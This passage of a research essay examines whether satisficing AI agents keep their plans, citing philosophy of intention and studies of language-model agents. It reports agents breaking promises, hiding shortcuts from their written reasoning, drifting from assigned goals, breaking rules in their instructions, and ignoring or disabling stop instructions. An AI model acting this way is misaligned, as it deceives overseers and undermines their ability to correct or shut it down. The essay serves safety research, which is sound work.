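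Suppose that in version B, after the coin lands tails, someone unexpectedly offers the agent a harmless 12 for sure, alongside the sure 2 and the gamble. The plan lists what to do at every point the agent foresaw, and this isn't one of them. The definition of resoluteness doesn't settle whether the agent should read "2 on tails" as covering anything that might happen after tails, and so turn down the 12, or decide that the plan no longer applies and choose again.

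The threshold doesn't settle the matter either. If the agent applies it to what lies ahead, both the sure 12 and the gamble pass, since the gamble is also worth 12 on average. If the agent applies it to the plan as a whole, the plan is worth 16 with the 12 and only 11 with the 2, but both are good enough. A designer who wants the agent to take the 12 but not the gamble has to supply another rule.

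Sometimes the agent can't keep its plan. Suppose the coin lands heads but the 20 is no longer available, leaving a choice of 15 or 10. An agent that judges afresh finds both good enough and may take the 10. An agent that still judges the whole plan, including the 2 it would have received on tails, values it at 8.5 with the 15 and 6 with the 10. Neither value is good enough, so if the agent maximises when nothing is good enough, it takes the 15. An agent can therefore reopen its plan and still take into account the branches that chance has ruled out.

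Evidence of an honest mistake can undermine a plan that the agent could still carry out. Suppose the agent learns after tails that the coin had only a 40% chance of landing heads. The corrected odds lower the plan's value to 9.2, below the threshold, and remove the surplus that had allowed the agent to hold back. At those odds, "20 on heads, gamble on tails" is worth 15.2, so a satisficer that judges whole plans now has to gamble.

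The agent shouldn't confuse this with ordinary learning. Suppose it knows from the start that the coin lands either heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. Heads then has a 50% chance, and the plan is worth 11. If the coin lands tails, the agent should be 90% sure that it favours tails. If the agent then revalued the plan, it would give heads an 18% chance and the plan a value of 5.24, and in version B it would gamble. But the original value of 11 already allowed for a coin that favours tails, so landing tails doesn't show that the agent valued the plan wrongly.

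Mistakes about values are harder for the agent to detect. If the designer overvalued the outcome scored at 20, perhaps because getting it damages something the scale leaves out, everything will still go as the agent expected, so someone else usually has to point out the mistake.

### Settled but revisable intentions

People's plans are full of gaps, so philosophers have had to ask when it makes sense to reopen them. Michael Bratman gives the best-known account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and restates it in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). People form intentions in advance because deliberating takes time and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Intentions would serve neither purpose if people kept reconsidering them, so the default is to leave them alone, though there are exceptions.

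Someone who has decided to go to the theatre has to reconsider if they learn that they can't get there, but normally has no reason to if they hear another good thing about the play. Other news, such as that the tickets cost more than expected or that a string quartet is playing that night, is what Bratman calls a prima facie trigger. It counts towards reconsidering, but reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans built around the play. It can therefore be reasonable to see the play even though they would have chosen the quartet if they had stopped to think.

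People rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges a habit by how well it can be expected to serve a person's desires in the long run. If a good habit leads someone not to reconsider on a particular occasion, not reconsidering is reasonable.

This invites an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. Smart argued that keeping a rule looks like "superstitious rule-worship" when breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman therefore holds that people should not always follow their habits. When it is obvious to someone that they would do better to reconsider, even allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering, they have to do so unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement.

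Bratman and McClennen disagree about this limit. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, McClennen recommends drinking the toxin even after the money has arrived, because a policy of sticking to such intentions leaves the agent better off. Bratman replies that by the afternoon drinking it will obviously be silly.

The unexpected 12 is like the string quartet, such an obvious improvement that Bratman would have the satisficer reconsider its plan. The satisficer already knew about the gamble when it made the plan, but after tails the gamble is obviously better than the 2 by the standard it then applies, so Bratman's view seems to let it gamble as well.

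His exception for distrusted judgement may prevent this. A designer chooses a modest threshold partly because the agent's scale might be wrong about extreme outcomes. Most of the gamble's apparent value comes from a small chance of 100, so the designer has reason to distrust a comparison that favours it.

Bratman also suggests that designers of AI systems needn't accept the limit. A person who justifies a habit by its results, and then refuses to look at the results in a particular case, reasons in two conflicting ways. A designer only has to choose whichever rule for reconsidering works best overall and build it in. Bratman accepts that in some cases the best rule might be McClennen's resolute choice, even though he rejects it as advice to reflective people.

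### Temptation or sound judgement

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton calls an intention a resolution if part of its function is to defeat contrary desires that the person fears they will have. Weakness of will, on his account, is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires. Persisting can also be unreasonable. Someone who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like would be stubborn to carry on if they were desperately thirsty after one day.

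Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it. A young smoker, for example, might resolve to give up today even though one more cigarette would do her little harm. If she had resolved to give up next week instead, she would have no reason to refuse it. If she reconsiders, her resolution is just one consideration among many and may be outweighed. But the resolution also gives her a reason not to reconsider when the only prompt is the craving she expected. So she can stick to it without having to conclude, against the evidence, that smoking this cigarette is a bad idea.

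This suggests a rule for the satisficer. It could resolve not to reopen its plan just because its prospects on tails look poor, since it could foresee that from the start. It could still reopen the plan for the sure 12, because it didn't make the resolution to keep itself from taking that. Holton also doesn't think an agent is weak-willed if it revises a resolution because it believes the resolution rested on a false premise, unless temptation produced that belief as a rationalisation. If the agent decides after tails that it had misjudged the coin, there would be reason to suspect such a rationalisation.

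However, once the agent reopens its plan to consider the new option worth 12, the gamble is also available, and the two are equally good by the threshold. The agent has to consider the new option without reconsidering the ones it had already ruled out.

The wish to gamble is less clearly a temptation. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Holton argues that temptation normally works by corrupting a person's judgement. But the satisficer has accurate beliefs and uncorrupted judgement. It wants to gamble because it applies its threshold only to the remaining options.

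Ginet's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* offers a test that doesn't depend on corruption. Someone making an ordinary resolution thinks that changing their mind later would be an error, so they can rationally hope that habit will prevent it. But someone who intends to drink the toxin knows that changing their mind will be the right response once they've been paid, so they can't rationally hope that habit will stop them.

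In version A, taking the 10 after heads would be an error by this test, because it leaves the whole plan worth 6. In version B, the agent finds the plans worth 11 and 16 equally acceptable before the toss, so by this test a later switch to the gamble is neither an error nor an improvement.

The designer therefore has to decide whether the agent's later wish to gamble is sound. If the gamble threatens harm that the scale leaves out, the wish is a temptation, and the designer should build an agent that doesn't reopen the question on tails. If the scale is complete and every gamble the agent faces should be worth at least 10, the wish is sound. The conservative rule is then the better choice because it lets the agent leave, whereas holding it to the 2 would be stubbornness.

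A block on reopening the question also has to withstand temptation. Holton's book treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let that intention be deflected. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation undermines both, because reasons for an end seem to carry over to the only sensible means of reaching it. If a smoker has resolved to quit, and reopening the question is the only sensible route to a cigarette, whatever seems to favour the cigarette will seem to favour reopening the question just as strongly. Liberman proposes pairing the original intention with a desire instead of a second intention.

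An artificial agent would face the same difficulty if it treated "reopen the plan" as another option with an expected value. After tails, reopening leads to a gamble worth 12, so reopening would meet the threshold and keeping to the plan would not. So the rule that blocks reopening has to lie outside the options the agent evaluates.

### Three definitions of commitment

AI researchers took up Bratman's theory in the late 1980s, which led to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach, in which a program stores its intentions separately from its beliefs and goals. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) formalizes the approach in a logic and defines three degrees of commitment, which differ in when an agent may drop an intention. The table applies them to an agent that intends to get the 20 after heads.

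| Commitment | Keeps the intention until | If the 20 disappears | If someone cancels the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | Gives up | Keeps trying while it thinks it can succeed |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Gives up, because a goal must seem achievable | Gives up if cancelling removes the goal |

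Another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms requires an agent to give up every intention eventually, so that it can't put things off for ever. A blindly committed agent can give up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it will always come to believe this, whatever has happened to the 20. This guarantees that it really succeeds only if its beliefs are also true.

Under all three definitions, the appearance of something better, such as the unexpected 12, is not itself a reason to stop. An open-minded agent will switch only if its goals change. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. If its end is a plan worth at least 10 and its means include the 2 on tails, it will never reopen the choice between the 2 and the gamble, but it will drop both the end and the means if someone gives it a different task. This is close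 to what the designer of a modest satisficer would want, except that the agent also turns down the 12.

### How often an agent should reconsider

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used simulations to test which degree of commitment works best. Cariani reviews their work in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024). The simulations used a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear at random. The agent scored points by walking to a hole before it vanished, and Kinny and Georgeff measured the total value of the holes it reached as a share of the total value of all the holes that appeared.

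One experiment placed agents on a changing grid and varied only how often they reconsidered their plans. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, a middling one after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold one, which Cariani prefers to call stubborn, only after finishing its current plan. When the grid changed slowly, bold agents did best because they wasted no time deliberating. When it changed very fast, cautious agents did best.

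Suppose, for example, that a hole is 10 steps away and will last 15 ticks, and that each step and each deliberation takes one tick. The stubborn agent arrives at tick 10. The cautious agent deliberates before every step, so it needs 20 ticks and arrives too late. But if the hole vanishes at tick 3, the stubborn agent wastes 7 more steps walking to it, while the cautious agent can turn towards another hole almost at once.

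Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered their plans at fixed intervals, regardless of what had happened. In an earlier Tileworld study, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette used a filter based on a design by Bratman, David Israel and Pollack. The filter screens out any option that conflicts with the current plan, unless that option offers at least a set number of extra points, in which case the agent considers it alongside the plan.

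Later researchers looked for better triggers. In a model by Martijn Schut and colleagues, the agent divides its average distance from every place on the grid by the number of new holes it thinks have appeared. It keeps its plan only if the result is greater than its distance from the hole it is heading for. Suppose that hole is 4 steps away and the average distance is 6. With one new hole, the result is 6, so the agent carries on. With two, the result is 3, so it reconsiders. Cariani objects that the rule ignores what the new holes are worth and how near they are.

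A trigger also has to be easy to check, because if working out whether to deliberate takes as much effort as deliberating, the agent might as well deliberate every time. Cariani therefore proposes that an agent reconsider when an option that conflicts with its plan does well enough on a single feature that the agent can check with almost no effort.

For a satisficer, which feature triggers reopening matters more than how much effort is saved. If the trigger is a gain of more than 5 points in expected value, both the gamble and the unexpected 12 reopen the plan after tails. If the trigger is a gain of more than 5 points in the worst outcome, only the 12 does, because it is guaranteed while the gamble may yield nothing. If a filter then admits only the new option, the agent compares the 12 with the planned 2 and takes the 12. This would resolve the example, but it would not protect against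 an option that guarantees 12 by drastic means.

### An instruction to stop

Suppose the coin lands heads and an operator immediately tells the agent to stop, which would leave it with nothing. A fully resolute agent takes the 20, because the plan "20 on heads, 2 on tails" contains no instruction to stop. An agent that follows the conservative rule also takes it, since it prefers 20 to nothing. Neither agent is acting out of hostility to its operator. But the operator may be trying to tell the agent that its scale was wrong, which is the kind of mistake the agent is least able to notice itself.

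The natural remedy is to add "if told to stop, stop" to the plan, so that the instruction becomes a foreseen event. Resoluteness then helps the operator, because the agent stops even though it would rather go on. It also helps with coordination. Bratman observes that people are more willing to make plans with someone they know to be reliable. They could likewise give an agent more freedom if they knew it would stop when told.

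The conservative rule is not enough here. Once the operator has asked the agent to stop, keeping to the plan is worth 0 and taking the 20 is worth 20, so the agent strictly prefers to leave its plan, and the rule allows this. Stopping on request therefore requires full resoluteness or a program that gives the agent no choice.

The agent must also first adopt a plan with the stopping clause, and its threshold may count against doing so. Suppose the operator will stop the agent 20% of the time, whichever way the coin lands.

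| Plan in version B | Ignores the instruction | Stops when told |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on heads, 2 on tails | 11 | 8.8 |
| 20 on heads, gamble on tails | 16 | 12.8 |

The modest plan that stops when told has an expected value below the threshold of 10. It would meet the threshold only if the chance of being stopped were at most one in eleven, about 9%. If the designer rules out plans that ignore the instruction to stop, the satisficer makes up for the value it expects to lose to interruptions by planning to gamble.

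The designer can lower the threshold to allow for interruptions, or credit a stopped run with the value the plan would still have produced. With the credit, the modest plan is worth 11 however often the operator intervenes. But the agent is then indifferent to whether the instruction reaches it, so a plan that begins by disconnecting the stop button also meets the threshold, and the designer has to rule out such plans separately. The credit also doesn't fix the conservative rule, because an agent stopped after tails would be credited with 2 and would still prefer to ignore the instruction and gamble.

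Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, has announced a team to build systems that are subordinate, controllable and designed to serve people, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. A designer with that aim could rank human control above finishing the task, so that the agent must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than break a rule.

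A satisficer built on this ranking would first discard every plan that ignores or obstructs the operator, then apply its threshold. If no remaining plan reached 10, it would fall short rather than use a discarded one. It would therefore no longer maximise when short if doing so meant breaking a rule. It could still gamble to reach its threshold, unless one of the rules forbade the gamble.

A stopping clause also covers only the instructions its designer thought of. The operator might ask the agent to pause, or to take the 10 instead, or might send the message through a colleague the agent doesn't recognise. The plan left out these possibilities, just as it left out the sure 12. A broader clause, such as "do whatever the operator asks", covers more of them, but then the agent can't value its plan without predicting what the operator will ask. The agent would also obey anyone who could pass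 for the operator, so the plan has to specify whose instructions count and how the agent should check who sent them.

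## Whether trained AI agents keep such commitments

The satisficers in the coin example follow whatever rule their designer writes down. Developers instead train neural networks to act as today's AI agents, and how such an agent treats its earlier plans depends largely on what its training rewarded.

### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Some methods score complete runs of a task and make the choices in high-scoring runs more likely. Over many runs, this favours the policy with the highest average score, and so the highest expected value ex ante. Value-based methods instead estimate how much reward is still to come after each action in each state. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so it chooses afresh in every state and has no plan to keep.

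If the reward in version B of the coin example is the number of points, both methods lead to the same behaviour. Scoring complete runs favours "20 on heads, gamble on tails" because it averages 16. A value-based agent learns that 20 is better than 10 after heads, and that the gamble, worth 12 on average, is better than 2 after tails. The methods agree because a better result on either branch always raises the overall average.

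Scoring complete runs and value-based training teach different choices when what the agent would do on one branch changes what it gets on another. For example, suppose Omega flips a coin, asks the agent for 100 on tails, and rewards it on heads only if it would have paid on tails. Paying has the higher average return, so scoring complete runs trains the agent to pay, provided that Omega responds to the agent's policy during training. A value-based agent learns to refuse because it compares only what it would have left after tails.

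Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved a general result of this kind. A value-based agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal for an agent that has that policy. Paying Omega isn't ratifiable, because even an agent that Omega expects to pay would be 100 better off refusing after tails. In their setting, a ratifiable policy always exists, but in some problems the agent normally can't settle on any policy. Suppose a predictor puts a prize in whichever of two places it thinks the agent is less likely to look. The only ratifiable policy is to look in each place half the time. An agent that favours the place with the higher estimated value will find that the prize is now in the other, and keep switching.

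These environments take their name from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. A value-based agent can settle only on taking both boxes, since together they always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies the problem using agents that plan for the worst case among the environments they consider possible, which is a different aim from keeping an average above a threshold.

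Developers often train language-model agents by scoring the result of a whole task, which favours policies that are good ex ante. But the trained agent still chooses each action based on the text currently in its context. Training can therefore reward sticking to a plan without giving the agent a commitment it would keep if that text changed.

### Putting a threshold into the reward

Neither method produces a threshold satisficer unless the reward encodes a threshold. Capping the points for each run at 10 instead trains a capped maximiser, which turns down the gamble after tails but may take the 10 after heads. The threshold is supposed to apply to an average over heads and tails, which can't be read from the score for a single run.

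A designer could instead run the policy through 100 tosses, average the points and cap the average at 10. "20 on heads, 2 on tails" averages 11 in the long run, but in about 14% of batches too few heads come up for the average to reach 10, so its mean capped score is about 9.94. "20 on heads, gamble on tails" averages below 10 in well under 1% of batches and scores almost exactly 10. This small difference pushes training towards the drastic option, but it nearly disappears with 1,000 tosses per batch.

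The designer could also stop training once the average reaches 10, but then the result depends on the initial policy. In version B, an untrained policy that picks each option half the time already averages 11. Training would stop immediately and leave an agent that gambles half the time after tails. Algorithms that pass a target from branch to branch avoid these problems by keeping the target in the program instead of the reward.

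Developers also have a hard time telling from a reward which habits it will produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more common. A developer could treat keeping to a declared plan as such a trait and check whether the reward selects for or against it.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

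No study has yet tested a trained agent as a resolute threshold satisficer. The nearest evidence comes from language-model agents that must stick to a goal or plan over a long task.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model was given a goal at the start, such as maximising profit, then received news and emails that favoured a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, without directly telling it to switch. The researchers measured drift by comparing how much of its budget each model invested in line with its original goal when this pressure was present and when it was absent, over 30 simulated quarters and 20 versions of the scenario. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift), models with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal scored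 between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift substantially. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

Another of their experiments is closer to resolute choice. The instructions told the agent to pursue one goal until the fund met a target, then return to its main goal and sell the unsuitable stocks it had bought in the meantime. The longer the agent had spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to continue patterns in their context as that context grows. If so, these agents may fail to carry out the plan because they continue what they were doing, whereas the satisficer on tails abandons it because it prefers the gamble.

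Newer models withstand direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All the models except the older GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had the newer models continue the task from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Replacing a model with a more capable one therefore doesn't guarantee that the new model will follow the original plan.

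In a further test, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the instructions with an emissions goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. An agent that ignores such a change is stubborn, because the people in charge have withdrawn the old goal. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents resistant to drift may be harder to correct.

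How well a model followed instructions was a poor predictor of whether it resisted drift. When a user's message contradicted the original instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the original instructions more often than most of the other models, yet it was among the most prone to drift. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift much more easily when the setting was a simulated emergency room, where they had to order a queue of patients.

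An agent's other values can also pull it away from its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke rules in their instructions when something in their surroundings appealed to a value such as security or privacy. GPT-5 mini drifted furthest towards such values, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. If training has taught a satisficer that more points are better, that value could similarly lead it to gamble.

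### Targets that turn into maximisation

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested in *BioBlue* whether language models stay within limits over long runs. They put Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini through 100-step text simulations, with ten runs for each model. In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity near a target despite random rises and falls, and both models largely succeeded. In another, with two independent quantities of this kind, both models systematically pushed one far beyond its target.

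In one of these runs, GPT-4o mini increased the amount it added from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, with a few interruptions, and finished almost 11,000 above a target of 100. Under the simulation's formula, adding 325 earned 325 points, but being so far above the target incurred a penalty of about 110,000. The model saw its rewards and penalties after every step, so it wasn't exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

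A further simulation let the model divide ten units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns on each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the same total from step 11 onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the totals reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Many runs went well for tens of steps before going wrong, so a short test would have missed the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including models copying their own recent actions and falling back on maximising when uncertain. They tested two small models from 2024, so current agents may do better.

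The success with a single quantity is mildly encouraging for a threshold satisficer, which has only one total to track. But the target in that case applied at every step. A resolute satisficer has a harder task than staying near a target. If the coin lands tails, it has to accept less than its threshold because of what it would have received on heads.

### Plans that agents declare

Many language-model agents write a plan before they start work. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared these plans with what the agents did, using Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4 on four sets of tasks. In one condition, the model declared a plan and then acted one step at a time with the plan in its context. A program counted the plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between.

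According to the summary of results, agents kept their plans in 22–45% of runs on three of the task sets, but Gemma 4 did so in only 12% of runs when repairing software. Agents usually kept longer plans less often, as these figures for DeepSeek-V4 show. Some groups of longer plans were small, so their figures are rough.

| Tasks | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
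| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 37% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 39% | 31% | 10% | 6% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 26% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 69% | 64% | 45% | 25% |

Departing from a plan isn't always a bad sign. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four language models tried to fix software faults. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix it, and check the result. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Some agents also failed to fix certain faults with the plan but fixed them without one. When following the plan, they had written a faulty test and then repeatedly changed the code to try to pass it.

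Still, every model fixed more faults overall with the standard plan than without a plan, although an incomplete plan was worse than none. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan to put the fix before the test that reproduces the fault, one model, Devstral-small, still wrote the test first. The agents seem to keep to a plan most easily when it matches how they learned to work in training. A plan to take the 2 on tails would match only if training had rewarded that kind of restraint.

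Neither study included a plan that required an agent to accept a poor result because another branch offered a better one. An agent that skips a test to save effort resembles Bratman's planner, who reconsiders when a better option is obvious. After tails, however, the satisficer has to turn down an option that looks better on the measure it uses.

### Promises, private plans and written reasoning

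Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine advanced models publicly promise a move in six one-shot games and then choose a move in private. The models broke their promises in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them wrote nothing to show they were aware of breaking a promise.

In a follow-up with three models playing ten rounds, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded each model's private plan before its announcement. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the moves that broke an announcement were already in the private plan. These agents did what they had privately decided, so they weren't failing to be resolute. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so its honesty in one setting is weak evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

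An agent can also sincerely promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that exceed the abilities an agent's setup gives it, such as a promise to remember something when the agent has no way to save it. Such a promise is defective from the start. Testing resolve therefore requires a promise that the agent can keep and intended to keep when it made it.

Reading an agent's reasoning isn't always a reliable way to check what it meant. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, choosing between money now and more money later. In one case, the model wrote that it would prefer $14 today, gave a reason, and then answered that it would wait. In another, it argued for taking $47 today over $924 later and chose the $47, but when the later payment was $925, it gave nearly the same argument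 and chose to wait.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

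If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. A designer who rewarded a satisficer for writing "I will take the 2, as planned" could similarly end up with an agent that writes this more often but gambles just as much.

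### Training a particular pattern of preferences

Researchers have had some success in deliberately training agents to have unusual preferences. Thornley proposed one such pattern, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), to keep agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with these preferences may prefer one course of events to another of the same length, but it has no preference between courses of different lengths. It should therefore have no reason to prolong its own operation.

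*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to follow this pattern in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. Its reward depends on how many coins it collects relative to the most it could have collected in a game of that length, and is lower when the agent keeps choosing the same length.

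Suppose the agent can play a short game with two coins or a long one with four. Collecting every coin earns 1 in either game, but repeating a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Two long games then earn at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while one of each can earn 2, so the agent does best to mix the lengths and collect every coin it can in each. The trained agents scored close to the maximum both for collecting coins and for choosing evenly between lengths.

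This shows that training can produce an agent that doesn't favour either of two outcomes even when one offers more coins, which is part of what a threshold satisficer needs. But a gridworld has very few kinds of choice, so high scores there are limited evidence about more open-ended tasks. A satisficer also has to stick to the plan it picked, which this reward doesn't train agents to do.

A designer could reward plan-keeping directly. Before the toss, the agent submits a plan. It earns 1 point if the plan is worth at least 10 and the agent follows it, and nothing otherwise. The designer calculates the plan's value from the known odds, so luck doesn't affect the reward. In version B, an agent that submitted "20 on heads, 2 on tails" earns the point after tails only if it takes the 2 instead of gambling. All three plans that meet the threshold earn the same, so the reward doesn't favour the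 gamble.

The plan should be a separate submission that software can compare with the agent's actions. Google's accidental experiment is a reason not to score the agent's reasoning along with the plan. The designer would also have to reject vague plans, since an agent could learn to write ones that fit almost anything it might do. The reward also requires the designer to know what each plan is worth. That is easy in the coin example, but on a real task the estimate might leave out the harm that makes an option drastic.

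### Help from outside the agent

Software around an agent can make up for some of its unreliability. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan in the agent's context every five steps, all four models fixed more faults. This supports keeping a plan in external memory, such as a file the agent consults regularly, so that the plan doesn't get lost among later text. But a reminder may not be enough for the satisficer, which may remember its plan after tails and still prefer the gamble.

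Oota and colleagues went further and used programs to control which step the agent works on next. With this control, the share of tasks completed rose from 48% to 92% for the household tasks in ALFWorld, but only from 36% to 44% for software repair. The strictest program, which never revises a plan, wasn't the best on either. The best method on ALFWorld tried several plans and picked the most promising result, so keeping to a single plan doesn't account for all of the gain.

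Such software binds the agent, much as Ulysses's crew bound him to the mast. The agent keeps to the plan because the software leaves it little choice, and this works only as long as the agent can't change the software. McClennen objected that binding can be wasteful, but writing a few lines of code may take a developer very little effort. If the software in version B removed the gamble after tails, the agent would take the 2 without being resolute. But the designer would have to know in advance to remove the gamble.

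A supervisor can also watch for departures that no one listed beforehand. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to detect and correct drift during the work. Drift is hard to detect because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. For example, a supervisor that looked only at the remaining options would approve the gamble after tails. The supervisor also needs the original plan and the agent's reason for accepting a poor result on tails.

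Newer models also seem better at resisting pressure from rewards. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, though an agent can abandon a plan without cheating.

Greater capability also creates new reasons to leave a plan. Suppose an agent adopts "20 on heads, 2 on tails" in version A, where tails gives it no choice. Before the toss, its developer replaces the underlying model with a stronger one, which discovers the gamble. The agent is now in version B, but its plan doesn't cover the gamble. If it reconsiders its options without regard to the plan, it will gamble after tails. As an agent's abilities grow during a task, it will more often meet options that its plan didn't cover, so a commitment to the plan's exact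 wording will restrain it less.

### A test for a resolute satisficer

Studies of how language models handle risk use choices like those in the coin example, but they mostly examine whether a model responds similarly when the conditions are the same, not whether it keeps to a plan. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports 90 trials per model, 30 in each of three conditions, and finds that most models were consistent in this sense. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), models that reason before answering were generally more consistent than conversational ones. A satisficer that gambles after every tails would count as consistent in this sense, even if it had planned to take the 2 each time.

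A direct test could use the coin example as follows:

1. The experimenter explains the odds and payoffs, and tells the agent that its behaviour over the whole task should be worth at least 10 on average and that anything above 10 is no better.
2. The experimenter offers the agent a plan. If the agent accepts it, the agent records it.
3. The agent does some unrelated work, so that the plan is no longer the most recent thing in its context.
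4. The coin lands, and the agent carries out its choice instead of just describing what it would do.
5. In separate runs, the experimenter offers the choice between the 2 and the gamble on its own, with a threshold of 10 and no earlier plan.

The main kinds of agent would then behave differently:

| Agent | After tails, having planned to take the 2 | After heads, having planned "10 on heads, gamble on tails" | Offered the 2 or the gamble on its own |
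|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Gambles | Takes the 20 | Gambles |
| Satisficer that judges afresh | Gambles | Takes either | Gambles |
| Satisficer with the conservative rule | Gambles | Takes the 10 | Gambles |
| Fully resolute satisficer | Takes the 2 | Takes the 10 | Gambles |

Two other kinds of agent could be mistaken for the resolute satisficer. One dislikes risk, but it would also take the 2 when offered the choice on its own. The other follows any plan in its context. The experimenter can detect it by offering the plan "10 on heads, 2 on tails", which has an expected value of only 6. A satisficer should refuse that plan when better ones are available, whereas the plan-follower would accept it and carry it out.

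The test would need many runs because language models can give different answers to the same question. An experimenter would need about 200 runs of each agent to reliably distinguish one that keeps its plan 90% of the time from one that keeps it 80% of the time. The ten runs per model in BioBlue were enough to reveal dramatic failures but not to measure a difference of that size. The experimenter should also vary the story and the numbers, since a model might recognise a textbook problem. Menon and colleagues saw signs that some of their models recognised they were being tested.

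Once an agent passes the basic version, the experimenter can make the plan harder to keep, for example by lengthening the work before the toss to 100,000 tokens, adding messages that praise the gamble, or having a stronger model take over with only the transcript. Comparing runs with and without a written reminder of the plan would show whether the agent had forgotten it or decided against it.

The same test could also measure how well training generalises. A developer could reward plan-keeping in stories about coins, then test the agent on delivery schedules or investments where one branch again makes up for another. If the agent took the equivalent of the 2 there too, it would probably have learned something general about keeping plans. If it did so only with coins, the developer would have little reason to expect it to keep a plan in other settings.
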